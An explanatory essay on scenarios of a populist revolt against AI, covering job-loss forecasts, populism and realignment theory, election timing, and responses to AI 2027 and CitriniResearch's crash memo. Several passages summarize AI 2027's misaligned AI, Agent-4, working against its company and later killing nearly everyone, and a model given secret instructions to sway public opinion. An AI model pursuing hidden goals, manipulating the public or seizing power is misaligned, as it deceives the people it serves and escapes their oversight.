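# Populist Backlash Against AI and Political Realignment in Scenarios of the AI Future

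## What the scenarios describe and the terms they use

Some scenarios of the future of artificial intelligence (AI) include a political revolt against the technology and the companies behind it. In the usual story, employers replace office workers, and later other workers, with cheaper AI systems. The workers end up unemployed or in worse jobs while the owners of the AI companies grow very rich. As anger spreads, a politician wins office by promising to confront the companies on behalf of ordinary people. The new government then bans or slows parts of AI, takes the companies into public ownership, or uses its power over them to stay in office.

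A scenario is a detailed story of a possible future that planners and investors use to test their plans. It is not by itself a forecast. CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), for example, is written as an investment memo from June 2028 and describes itself as "a scenario, not a prediction". In it, US unemployment stands at 10.2%, share prices have fallen 38% from their peak, and a movement called Occupy Silicon Valley has blockaded the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, for three weeks. Politicians are arguing over payments to displaced workers and over a public claim on the returns from AI. The memo ends a few months before the presidential election, so it covers street protest but no election result.

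Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) intend *AI 2027* as a prediction and call it their best guess. In the scenario, public anger achieves little. Ten thousand people protest in Washington in late 2026, and by mid-2027 60% of the public disapproves of the leading AI company while 25% approves. The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and continues its AI race with China.

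Other scenarios begin differently. In a post on the blog *Artificial Debates*, an opportunistic political force first notices how many people already dislike AI, then builds a professional movement around the demand to ban it. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire describes job losses that put pressure on whoever governs and lead to a hasty and damaging law, with no populist involved. Many discussions of AI risk leave the revolt out. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of steps. It finds five speakers arguing that disruption will outpace the institutions meant to cope with it, but only one arguing that automation ends in revolution or authoritarian control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that a scenario with a passive public omits a major part of any plausible future.

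As of December 2026, the world is near the start of the scenarios. The leading models can carry out long tasks such as writing software with little supervision, and McGuire cites two studies in which their capabilities double about every four months. Graduates complain that AI is closing off entry-level jobs, but the mass unemployment described in the scenarios has not happened.

### The chain of steps

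In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht sums up the common version as job losses followed by politicians who want to say something about them, and calls it "directionally right, but vague". It is vague mostly about what happens between those two events. The full story needs seven steps.

1. Harm: AI costs people something they notice, such as a job, a pay rise or a career they trained for.
2. Blame: they hold AI or its owners responsible, and not trade, immigration, interest rates or their own manager.
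3. Salience: the grievance weighs enough to affect how they vote.
4. A party or leader takes it up and makes it a reason to choose one side over another.
5. Electoral victory: that party or leader wins enough power to govern.
6. Policy: the new government does something to AI that its predecessor would not have done.
7. Effect: the policy changes how AI develops, how democracy works, or both.

Harm in this sense includes more than unemployment. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, points out that a worker loses economic power when an algorithm monitors the job, when a model displaces professional judgment, or when a customer can compare the price with an automated alternative. Unemployment figures would miss these losses, which can happen well before anyone claims a benefit. Data centers, the large computing sites that run AI, can also cause anger where nobody has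 lost a job, because they compete with residents for electricity.

### Populism, backlash and salience

In *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004), the political scientist Cas Mudde defines populism as an ideology that divides society into two homogeneous and hostile groups, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and holds that politics should express the general will of the people. The paper is the standard reference on populism and has been cited thousands of times, according to the populism blog POP (2024). The opposites of populism are elitism, which keeps the same division but sides with the elite, and pluralism, which sees society as many groups with different and legitimate wishes.

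Mudde distinguishes populism from simple, emotional talk, which he calls demagogy, and from giveaways before an election, which he calls opportunism. Politicians of every kind use both. He also calls populism "thin-centred", meaning that it has few ideas of its own and is combined with fuller ideologies such as socialism or nationalism. It therefore appears both on the right, as in the Austrian Freedom Party, and on the left, as in the Dutch Socialist Party. Mainstream politicians use it too, and Mudde's examples include Tony Blair's New Labour in Britain. The US People's Party of the late nineteenth century was one of the defining cases.

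By this definition, plenty of hostility to AI companies is not populist. A legislator who wants safety tests before a model's release, or a tax on data centers, may be willing to bargain with the industry. Populists treat the companies as an enemy of the people and any compromise with them as a betrayal. The difference matters for policy because a populist movement has trouble accepting only part of what it asked for.

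Mudde's account also bears on the fourth step. He argues that the voters populists appeal to seldom take the initiative and become active only in special circumstances, above all when long-standing resentment combines with a perceived threat to their way of life and an attractive leader. If that holds for AI, widespread anger could lead to no political action for years because no one organizes it.

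An anti-AI backlash is organized public opposition to AI, its builders or its data centers. Examples in *Why do we need social singularity?* include hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and the 2023 campaign by the Writers Guild of America, the Hollywood screenwriters' union, for rules on AI use. A union that strikes for a contract clause is part of the backlash without being populist.

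Salience is how much an issue influences a person's vote, which can differ widely from what the person thinks about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from late May and early June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. British opinion of AI also looks negative. *Artificial Debates* cites a survey of nearly 3,000 adults in which 69% were concerned about AI and 19% were excited, but these figures don't measure how much AI influences votes.

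However, someone whose employer has replaced her with software may well answer the top-two question with "jobs" or "the cost of living", and a politician who ties those worries to AI could still win her vote. So AI's low ranking as a named issue is closer to a minimum estimate of its electoral weight than a maximum.

### Restriction, nationalization and capture

What a government does to AI at the sixth step can take three forms that the scenarios often run together.

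Restriction covers laws or local decisions that stop, slow or limit the building or use of AI. Examples include bans on some uses and data center moratoriums, which temporarily ban the building of data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national moratorium until strong regulation is in place.

Nationalization is government ownership or direct control of AI companies, in whole or in part. In *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, Gardels describes a proposal by Sanders for a one-time 50% tax on the large AI companies, payable in stock. The government would receive voting shares and board seats, which would let it block decisions. This would be partial nationalization, and it would also create a public wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds company shares and pays out or spends the returns for the public. Such a fund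 can also exist without government control of the companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a 2.5% tax payable in shares. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, accepts a public fund but opposes direct government ownership of the companies.

Capture means that a movement or leader gains power over AI companies and uses it for political advantage. ("Regulatory capture" usually means the reverse, an industry controlling its regulator.) Capture does not depend on ownership. A president who can grant or withhold contracts and permits might have considerable influence over a private company, while a state-owned company with an independent board might resist. Surveillance is one power that capture could bring. According to McGuire, AI makes it cheap for a government to track every citizen through phone locations, purchases and browsing records that it can buy from data brokers.

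A government could instead pay people through unemployment insurance, retraining or a basic income. But workers at risk want more than money. *Meeting the Coming Wave* brings together research in which citizens also want governments to slow technological change, regulate AI and protect existing work. US legislators have so far offered little on that scale. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reviews three years of state bills on AI and finds that the labor-related ones are modest, mostly limiting surveillance of workers and automated hiring and firing.

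### Realignment

Political realignment is a lasting change in which groups of voters support which party. In the classic account, *A Theory of Critical Elections* (Key, 1955) argues that some elections reveal a shift within the electorate that is "both sharp and durable". Key's evidence came from New England towns. In 1928 the Democratic presidential candidate, Al Smith, drew in low-income, urban, Catholic voters from recent immigrant families. Somerville, a city of such voters next to Boston, had swung heavily to the Democrats by that year, while Ashfield, a Protestant farming town of 860 people, had moved the other way. The gap between them lasted through the 1952 election.

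Key contrasted this with the New Hampshire vote of 1932, during the Depression. In the 25 towns with the largest Democratic gains, the party's share of the vote rose sharply, then fairly quickly fell back to its old position relative to other towns. Key thought many lifelong Republicans had voted for a change and then returned to their party, though he warned that town totals cannot show what individual voters did. Mass unemployment from AI could easily produce the same pattern, in which angry voters throw out a government and then go back to voting as they did before.

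In 1970, Walter Dean Burnham built a larger theory on Key's. According to the study notes in Wikisum's *Burnham*, he described a recurring cycle in which voters' loyalties stay stable for a long period, stop matching what people care about, and then change abruptly. Protest parties that draw voters from both sides and reach about 5% of the electorate are an early sign of that change. A small anti-AI party would therefore be worth watching even if it won no elections.

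Mayhew (2002), in *Electoral Realignments*, argued that the essential claims of this theory are wrong and that American politics never followed the schedule it proposed. He accepted 1932 as a realignment and disputed the rest. Wikisum's *Mayhew* describes his alternative as a mix of large, medium and small changes, often with immediate causes. Campbell (2006), in *Party Systems and Realignments in the United States, 1868–2004*, applied a simpler test to election returns, looking for durable and substantial shifts in the national balance between the parties. He found such shifts around 1896 and 1932, and a slow one toward the Republicans that reached presidential voting in 1968 and Congress only in 1994. The evidence for 1896 is the weakest, because the shift in presidential voting passes the usual statistical threshold only when Campbell leaves out the unusual three-way race of 1912.

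Mayhew's criticism most weakens the idea that a realignment is due, or that tension must build until it causes one. Lasting changes in party support do happen, sometimes over decades, but nothing in the historical record makes one likely at a particular date. For AI, a realignment would mean that some identifiable group, such as office workers, recent graduates or people who live near data centers, changes party because of AI and still votes that way several elections later. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, thinks one is already forming. In remarks quoted by Gardels, he says that blue-collar workers and young white-collar workers now voice the same worries, and calls them "a new coalition". No single election can confirm a realignment, including the US midterms of November 2026. If 2028 turns out to be the first presidential election in which AI weighs heavily, it will be well into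 the 2030s before anyone can confirm that a realignment has happened.

### How likely is the whole chain?

A story with many steps is less likely than any one of them, because every step has to come true. Take an invented example. Suppose each of the first six steps, from harm to policy, has a 70% chance, and suppose they are independent, so that one step makes no other more or less likely. The chance of all six is 0.7 multiplied by itself six times:

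0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12

Each step is a good bet, and yet the story as a whole fails about seven times in eight.

Real steps are not independent. The correct figure for each one is its chance given that the earlier steps have already happened, and severe job losses would probably make blame, salience and a willing politician all more likely at once. Suppose, as a second invented example, that a severe AI shock and a mild one are equally likely, and that each step has a 90% chance in the severe case and a 50% chance in the mild one. The average for any single step is still 70%, but the chance of all six rises to about 27%. That chance could reach at most 70%, if the steps always happened or failed together.

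Early steps in the story can also make later ones less likely. In *AI 2027*, the government anticipates the anger and buys it off. This might not work, since *What is Work For?* (2026) notes that generous welfare spending did not appear to soften the political backlash to earlier technological change.

The arithmetic applies to only one route to restriction or nationalization. A town council can refuse a data center without any populist in national office, and in *AI 2027* the White House draws up plans to seize lagging companies' data centers for national security, with no popular movement behind the plans. Restriction or nationalization is therefore more likely than the full sequence of revolt, election and policy that usually leads to it in the scenarios.

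## The view that public anger will come too late or stay too weak

Some forecasters expect AI to advance too fast for a political revolt to develop fully. The most detailed version of this view is *AI 2027*, a scenario released in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows OpenBrain, an invented company that stands for whichever US firm leads the field, as it uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain has a superhuman AI programmer in March 2027 and superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every mental task, by December. Scott Alexander, a co-author, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that in the scenario the US and China "pursue full automation over public objections".

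### What the public does in the scenario

Those objections start early in *AI 2027*, and the table tracks them through the scenario. Net approval is the share of people who approve of OpenBrain minus the share who disapprove. The last two rows come from the ending in which the company slows down.

| Date in the story | What happens | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs, and the market for junior programmers is in turmoil | 10,000 people protest in Washington |
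| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases a cheap AI worker that outperforms its typical employee | Net approval of −35% |
| August 2027 | The White House commits itself to the race with China | Net approval falls toward −40% |
| October 2027 | The press learns that OpenBrain's newest AI may be out of control | 20% name AI as the country's most important problem |
| March 2028 | Presidential primaries | Net approval of about −20%; AI is the first thing on voters' minds |
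| July 2028 | The US and China sign a treaty on AI | Americans feel optimistic about AI for the first time in years |

Until October 2027, the public in the scenario knows little about how capable AI has become, because OpenBrain keeps its best models for internal research. In early 2027, about 200 company researchers and 50 government officials know the full abilities of the strongest model, according to a footnote in the copy of the scenario that the user Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Another footnote says that only the White House can stop the company, because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. There is also little warning in the economy. By October, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created jobs, and unemployment has risen only 1% in a year.

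Then a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo warning that the newest system, Agent-4, seems to be working against OpenBrain. Congress subpoenas the company's executives, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. European leaders, who had no idea how far the technology had come, hold summits to demand a pause. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deploying them, but it counted only public release as deployment. The White House sets up a joint committee of officials and company leaders, which must decide whether OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4.

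In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans favor talks, but the president refuses because the US is winning. After that the objections fade. By mid-2028 a superintelligent AI is advising the government, tax revenue is soaring, and politicians are so generous to displaced workers that people no longer mind losing their jobs. People laugh at anyone who still warns about AI. The AI has been pursuing its own goals, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

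In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down, partly because of public pressure and partly because its members fear that OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, has goals the company didn't intend. Congress sends displaced workers payments like those of the COVID pandemic. In February 2028, populists on the left and right demand stricter controls, and by Super Tuesday in March most voters want AI to stop. No candidate promises that. They all offer a safety net, tough treatment of OpenBrain's leaders, and some mix of beating China and staying safe. Superintelligence arrives in April. In May, the public gets a superhuman model with secret instructions to make people feel better about AI. The vice president, who trailed badly in March, leads by five points in September and wins easily in November.

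Public anger achieves more in this ending than Alexander's summary suggests. Whether humanity survives depends on two votes on a ten-member committee, and public pressure helps to change them. The pressure delays superintelligence by only about four months, from December 2027 to April 2028, but OpenBrain uses the time to build a system whose reasoning people can check. The pressure also works through a leak and some frightened officials, more than a year before the presidential election. *AI 2027* therefore makes a better case that an election would come too late than that anger is useless. In the scenario, the anger also depends on luck, since the big backlash begins only when one insider talks to a newspaper.

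### The 4% forecast

The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought *AI 2027* underestimated how angry people would be about AI systems that can hack on their own. In its reply to critics, the AI Futures Project stood by its prediction that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll, partly because the most alarming abilities would stay secret. The group also argued that even problems that worry many people score low on Gallup's question. Climate change had scored 1% the month before, and the group doubted that hacking AI would cause more than four times as much concern.

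The 4% figure is hard to reconcile with the 20% who name AI in the story by October 2027, unless it describes the months before the leak. In that case, the number would stay that low only until the leak.

The question is open-ended: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). The September 2026 results in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* have no separate line for AI. The nearest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", stands at 1%, as do the environment and climate, so the comparison that the group drew in 2025 still holds a year and a half later. Unemployment is also at 1%, so few worries about AI could be counted under "jobs", though broader answers about the economy may include some.

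So far the evidence favors the forecast. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that more people than in past years think AI does more harm than good, yet the technology category has stayed tiny and would have to quadruple to reach 4%. But the forecast is for 2027, which has not started. A low score is also better evidence of how people will vote than of whether officials will feel pressure. In the scenario, four in five Americans still name some other problem at the height of the backlash, but in one of the endings the pressure helps change the committee's decision.

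Another critic, Max Harms, expected even less public anger than the scenario depicts. He thought the public would not take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models, and that AI companies would be more popular than OpenBrain is in the scenario. The group answered that OpenAI's net approval was already −24% and would probably fall further as people lost their jobs.

### Whether an election can come in time

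The next US presidential election is on November 7, 2028, and the winner takes office on January 20, 2029. The House of Representatives elected in November 2026 also sits until January 2029. A populist movement that wants to replace the federal government therefore has to wait about two years.

Whether that is too long depends on the pace of AI, and the AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts of that pace more than once. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, the group explained that 2027 was its single most likely year for AI as capable as humans. Its medians, the dates by which it thought such AI was as likely as not to arrive, were somewhat later. The copy posted by Manuel gives medians between 2028 and 2030 for a superhuman programmer.

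The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier during 2026. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. A mid-year update shortened the forecasts slightly, and the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 shortened them sharply. The November update reports that all its contributors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. It puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

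The pace of *AI 2027* gives a rough estimate of when superintelligence would follow from these dates. In the race ending, it comes nine months after the superhuman programmer and four months after an AI that outdoes the best human researchers. If automated coding had arrived in late 2029, as Kokotajlo expected at the start of 2026, superintelligence would have followed in 2030, more than a year into the new president's term. If automated coding arrives in mid-2028, superintelligence follows in the spring of 2029, a few months after the inauguration. On the November forecast, if AI can replace the best researchers by the end of December 2027, superintelligence follows by the end of April 2028, about six months before the election and almost nine before the inauguration.

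So the timing argument became much stronger within a single year, but only because the forecasts changed. The milestones also differ slightly between updates, and the speed of the last stage is a guess. The scenario treats it as plausible that progress during 2027 would be up to five times slower or faster than it describes. At a fifth of the speed, the last four months would become twenty, and superintelligence would arrive in August 2029, seven months into the new presidency.

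The argument also assumes that voters must remove a government before AI policy can change. A president or party that fears losing in November 2028 can act well before then. In the slowdown ending, the vice president already campaigns in March on having kept OpenBrain from building dangerous superintelligence, although only his message changes at that point, not the policy.

In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the scenario, calls the current path a "really scary status quo". He and his colleagues want a deal between the major powers that would spread the development of superintelligence over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. A decade would include two or three presidential elections, so voters could see the effects of one stage of development before choosing who governs during the next.

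### Whether a backlash slows AI before anyone votes

Anton Leicht objected that AI progress would slow down by itself as the technology became more important. He called this homeostatic progress, by analogy with a body that keeps its temperature steady. In his account, nimble start-ups turn into corporate service providers, computing power used to serve customers is no longer available for research, and society pushes back. In its reply to critics of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project agreed that these effects are real and important, but expected most of the development to happen behind closed doors, before AI had spread widely enough to trigger them.

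Leicht had predicted this answer and thought that financial pressure would rule it out. He argued that technology companies and governments are betting on predictions about AI, and that as the sums grow they will want more proof that the bet is paying off. That proof has to come from the fast, successful deployment of products that people use. If he is right, a company cannot finish superintelligence in secret. It has to sell its AI widely along the way, so the people whose jobs the AI threatens can organize while the company still needs capital, staff and electricity.

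The group replied that the final burst of progress would take only about a year, and that private demonstrations would keep investors providing money for that long. It pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a company that had reached a $30 billion valuation without making a product.

Safe Superintelligence is a small company to use as an example. *AI 2027* puts the capital spending behind OpenBrain's 2026 computing hardware at $200 billion, more than six times the value of Safe Superintelligence. The group's case is stronger for a single year, though. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing, a gap that investors could easily cover after a convincing demonstration. If the burst took three or four years and the company had to pay for new data centers in each, it would find it much harder to go without visible results.

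Competition could force a release even if investors did not. In July 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain releases its cheap AI worker after rivals have released strong models of their own. The scenario therefore includes the visible deployment that Leicht expects, and the unpopularity too. It differs from his account in the effects of that unpopularity, since OpenBrain keeps the president's support and barely slows down until the leak. The main disagreement is over whether an AI company that most people dislike would lose anything it needs, such as a permit or a funding round, within a few months. A protest movement would probably struggle to block a power line within a year, but a nervous investor could pull out in that time.

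### Unrest as one shock among several

A writer called Yitzi answered the scenario with *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest together push the breakthrough into the next decade. In the replies to critics of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project accepted that this could happen and explained why its own story had left such events out. Suppose that a crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance. Each will probably not happen, so a scenario that follows the likelier path at every turn contains none of them. But if the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

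1 − 0.7³ = 1 − 0.343 ≈ 0.66

The 30% figures are only an illustration, but they affect how to read the scenario. The public in *AI 2027* fails to stop the race partly because the scenario follows the single path the group thought most likely. The group could have written the same story while believing there was a substantial chance of serious unrest. It gives shocks of this kind as one reason its median dates were later than its most likely date.

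Unrest adds only about 15 points to the chance of at least one shock, which is already 1 − 0.7², or 51%, with just the crash and the war. In practice the shocks would also tend to come together, since a crash that puts people out of work makes protest more likely. If all three always happened together or not at all, the chance of at least one would be just 30%. Still, a shock that delayed superintelligence by only a year would matter, because it would move the date from April 2028 to April 2029, when a new president would be in office.

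### Dependence on AI

Waiting could also weaken the public's wish to stop AI, because more people will rely on it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments that later decide to restrain advanced AI will still be able to. He considers an international ban on training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. Inspectors would enforce it by monitoring the data centers that hold the chips.

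Barnett argues that as AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life, the most noticeable drawbacks of restraining it will grow. Investors will have bet large sums on further progress. Many people may actively support AI because it does dangerous work, contributes to medicine or keeps them company, or because companies promise that it soon will. AI companies will lobby, and could use their own systems to persuade the public. Barnett mentions a documented case in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

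Barnett rates the companies' influence as reversible, dependence as difficult to reverse, and some of the technical changes as almost impossible to undo. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but only a few are needed to run it afterward, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Better methods also cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates Barnett cites. Over the two years before the next inauguration, a training run that needs 100,000 chips would come to need about 11,000 at the slow rate and 28 at the fast one. A president who won on a promise to stop AI could then have the voters' full support and still be unable to find everyone training a dangerous model.

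Unlike this technical problem, the argument about dependence rests on public opinion, and it is less certain. Barnett himself notes that job displacement, or the misuse of AI by criminals and others, might counteract the public's support. The spread of AI through the economy causes both dependence and displacement, often in different people. Barnett's plan would also let everyone keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous, so a voter could keep a favorite chatbot and still want to ban the training of its successor. *AI 2027* depicts both feelings in July 2027, when 10% of Americans, mostly young, consider an AI a close friend, while most of the public disapproves of OpenBrain.

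## The view that job losses will produce a populist revolt

Other writers expect the anger to come early enough to matter, because they think AI will put large numbers of people out of work while voters can still do something about it. They disagree about how many job losses it would take, and about whether angry voters would need someone to organize them.

### Citrini's crash

CitriniResearch gives the fullest account of how the job losses might happen, in an imagined memo from June 2028 that was published in February 2026. James van Geelen, who runs the research firm, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, wrote the memo, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. It alarmed investors, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it might have helped cause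 that week's dip in share prices.

The story begins in late 2025, when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, become good at programming. Companies can now threaten to build the software they used to rent, and one large firm uses the threat to get a 30% discount from its supplier. Software makers lose revenue, cut staff and put the savings into AI. In the story, ServiceNow, a real company that sells office software, lays off 15% of its workforce in October 2026. Its customers are laying people off too, and they need fewer licenses because ServiceNow charges per user.

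Every company with a large office staff then makes the same calculation. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver, and newcomers like her push down the pay of people already doing that work. Laid-off professionals spend less, and so do their former colleagues, who fear they are next. Companies that sell to them lose revenue and buy more AI to cut costs, which leads to more layoffs. The US is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. India's software-services firms lose contracts to AI, and the rupee falls 18% against the dollar in four months.

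The damage reaches the financial system through loans to software companies. Lenders had assumed subscription revenue would keep coming in, and part of the money they lent was household savings held by life insurers. Defaults spread, and markets crash in November 2027. Mortgages are the next worry, because borrowers with excellent credit took out loans they could afford only on their old salaries. By June 2028, home prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year, and late payments are rising in cities with many technology and finance workers. Nationally, though, delinquencies are still well below 2008 levels, and the memo ends before any full mortgage crisis.

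Only a few paragraphs of Citrini's scenario are about politics. Because the government mostly taxes wages, federal revenue is 12% below forecast, just as more people need help. The administration is considering a Transition Economy Act, which would fund payments to displaced workers through borrowing and a tax on the computing power used to run AI. A more radical bill, the Shared AI Prosperity Act, would give the public a claim on the returns from AI and pay households a dividend. Neither bill would ban or directly limit AI. The right calls the payments Marxism and warns that taxing computing power would hand the lead to China. The left suspects that the AI companies helped to write the tax. The Occupy Silicon Valley protests keep growing, but no party takes up their cause and no populist leader emerges.

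### The economists' objections

Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal arguing that the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

One of the memo's own examples shows a problem with its economics. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Workers lose $30 million. AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the other $15 million goes to the company's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. The $30 million is still in the economy, so total spending falls only if the people who gain it spend less of it than the workers did, and neither investment nor government spending makes up the difference.

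Citrini argues that machines buy nothing and that the gains go to a small group of owners. Rich people save a larger share of their income, so consumer spending could well fall for a while, especially during a financial panic. But in the memo, the big technology companies also spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centers, which pays builders, electricians and equipment makers. Consumer spending seems unlikely to fall fast enough to outweigh this investment for years.

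The drop in spending that the memo predicts depends in large part on fear. The memo assumes that white-collar workers account for about 75% of discretionary spending, and that a 2% fall in their employment cuts total discretionary spending by 3–4%. If 2% of typical white-collar workers stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by 0.02 × 75%, or 1.5%. The rest of the drop must come from unusually well-paid people losing their jobs, or from employed people saving in case they lose theirs. The second group also matters for politics, because people who fear losing their jobs can vote for a populist without being laid off.

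The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for testing policy, describes both outcomes. In one scenario, luxury spending and investment keep the economy growing fast while unemployment rises above recession levels. In another, lost wages cancel almost all the growth that Britain expected from AI, partly because the profits go to companies overseas. A collapse in demand may therefore be more likely in countries that import their AI than in the US, where many of the AI companies' owners live and invest.

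Economists also doubt that the job losses will be so large. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay by the political economist Andrew Hall, cites a survey in which economists expected US unemployment of around 5%. Even if AI advanced rapidly, they expected only 6% in both 2030 and 2050. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted 10–20% within five years, a range that includes Citrini's 10.2%.

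The economists' side usually cites bank tellers as a precedent. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose for twenty years. Citrini replies that AI will also learn to do whatever new jobs appear. The two sides disagree about whether laid-off workers could find other work that AI could not soon do more cheaply. Economists in the survey also disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI would become.

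### Evidence from the job market

In May 2026, Hall saw little sign in US employment figures that people were losing their jobs to AI. Call centers are a good place to look for early losses, since customer service jobs are among the most exposed to AI. Even there, a decline is not certain. Fortune (2026) reports that some economists expect AI to make workers more productive and so increase employment, while other researchers think AI's weaknesses will keep the call center industry going.

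AI may also make it easier to hire people abroad. Fortune describes earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%, and the economist Emma Harrington suggests that the same thing may now be happening to labor. If she is right, an American who loses a call center job partly because of AI may see it go overseas and blame trade instead of AI. A populist could still win that person's vote by promising tariffs.

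The evidence on entry-level hiring is harder to interpret. GO-Science concludes that hiring has slowed more for entry-level jobs and for jobs exposed to AI, but finds little robust evidence that AI is the cause. Hall points out that recent US graduates, who used to have a lower unemployment rate than workers as a whole, now have a slightly higher one. The two rates crossed in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release, and a long rise in the number of graduates is a likelier explanation than AI. Graduates who can't find work may blame AI anyway, and politicians could use that belief to seek votes.

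Counts of layoffs caused by AI would settle part of this question, but Hall argues that nobody can yet attribute job losses to AI with much precision. Companies' own explanations are weak evidence, since some may attribute layoffs to AI to impress investors and others may avoid mentioning that AI was the cause.

Slow adoption may be one reason the losses remain small. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and 70% in Britain, include tasks that AI could perform, assist with or speed up, according to estimates in GO-Science's report. Yet only about one in four British firms uses AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees do. The absence of mass unemployment in December 2026 doesn't refute Citrini's memo, because the unemployment rate in its scenario still looks ordinary at that point. But the losses so far are much too small to support a forecast of 10% unemployment by themselves.

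### Hall's jobless prosperity

A revolt could happen even without Citrini's crash. Hall considers a case in which the economy booms, as the critics expect, while people lose their jobs, as the AI companies expect. He calls the result the politics of jobless prosperity. In the Great Depression, the financial elite lost money along with farmers and the unemployed, which helped make the New Deal possible. In an AI boom, people who lost their jobs would watch the owners of AI get richer, and Hall thinks they would be furious at being shut out.

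In May 2026, Hall did not think a populist backlash had started. He uses "backlash" only for concrete demands to punish or restrict AI companies, and he saw mostly anxiety. He thought opposition to data centers might owe more to ordinary objections to local construction than to AI. Senator Sanders's proposal to take half the stock of the large AI companies is close to what Hall had in mind, though it falls far short of a mass movement.

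Hall predicts the real backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people widely blame AI. He admits the number is arbitrary, but he bases it on estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. Losing two points of the vote would have been enough to turn Donald Trump's 2024 victory into a defeat. If unemployment rose by five or six points, as it did in the Great Recession, Republicans would very likely suffer a heavy defeat in 2028.

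Those estimates come mostly from times when growth and employment fell together, so they may not hold in a boom. They also measure something narrower than a revolt. Voters who punish the president's party usually elect the other major party, which may have no plan to restrict AI. Even the threshold looks distant, since the economists forecast that rapid progress in AI would add only about one percentage point to unemployment. But they also expect rapid progress to lead more people to stop looking for work, and official statistics don't count those people as unemployed. Anger could therefore grow a good deal before it showed up in Hall's measure.

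The revolt could also spread well beyond those who lose their jobs. Hall draws on research finding that voters judge the economy partly by what happens to people like themselves, such as neighbors and colleagues. Parents whose daughter can't find a first job may change their vote even if their own jobs are safe. This makes it hard to say which party would suffer. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, expects AI to weaken educated, mostly Democratic workers and strengthen working-class men with vocational training. Hall is less sure, because complicated office jobs combine many tasks, and simpler jobs outside the office may be easier for AI to take over completely.

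### Whether companies can buy off the revolt

AI companies have recognized the danger and proposed policies to address it. OpenAI has proposed a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a national public wealth fund and a tax on automation. Anthropic has suggested taxes on computing power and a program for displaced workers, modeled on existing aid for people who lose their jobs to trade. Hall takes the proposals seriously but thinks they will not prevent a populist movement.

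Hall's main reason is that the people who need a social contract have usually had to fight for it. Franklin Roosevelt designed the New Deal while strikers occupied factories and Huey Long, a populist senator from Louisiana, demanded something more radical. Displaced workers have not organized yet, so the companies have nobody to bargain with. When those workers do organize, Hall expects them to treat the companies' proposals as an opening offer from the side that caused the harm, and they may accept the money and ask for more.

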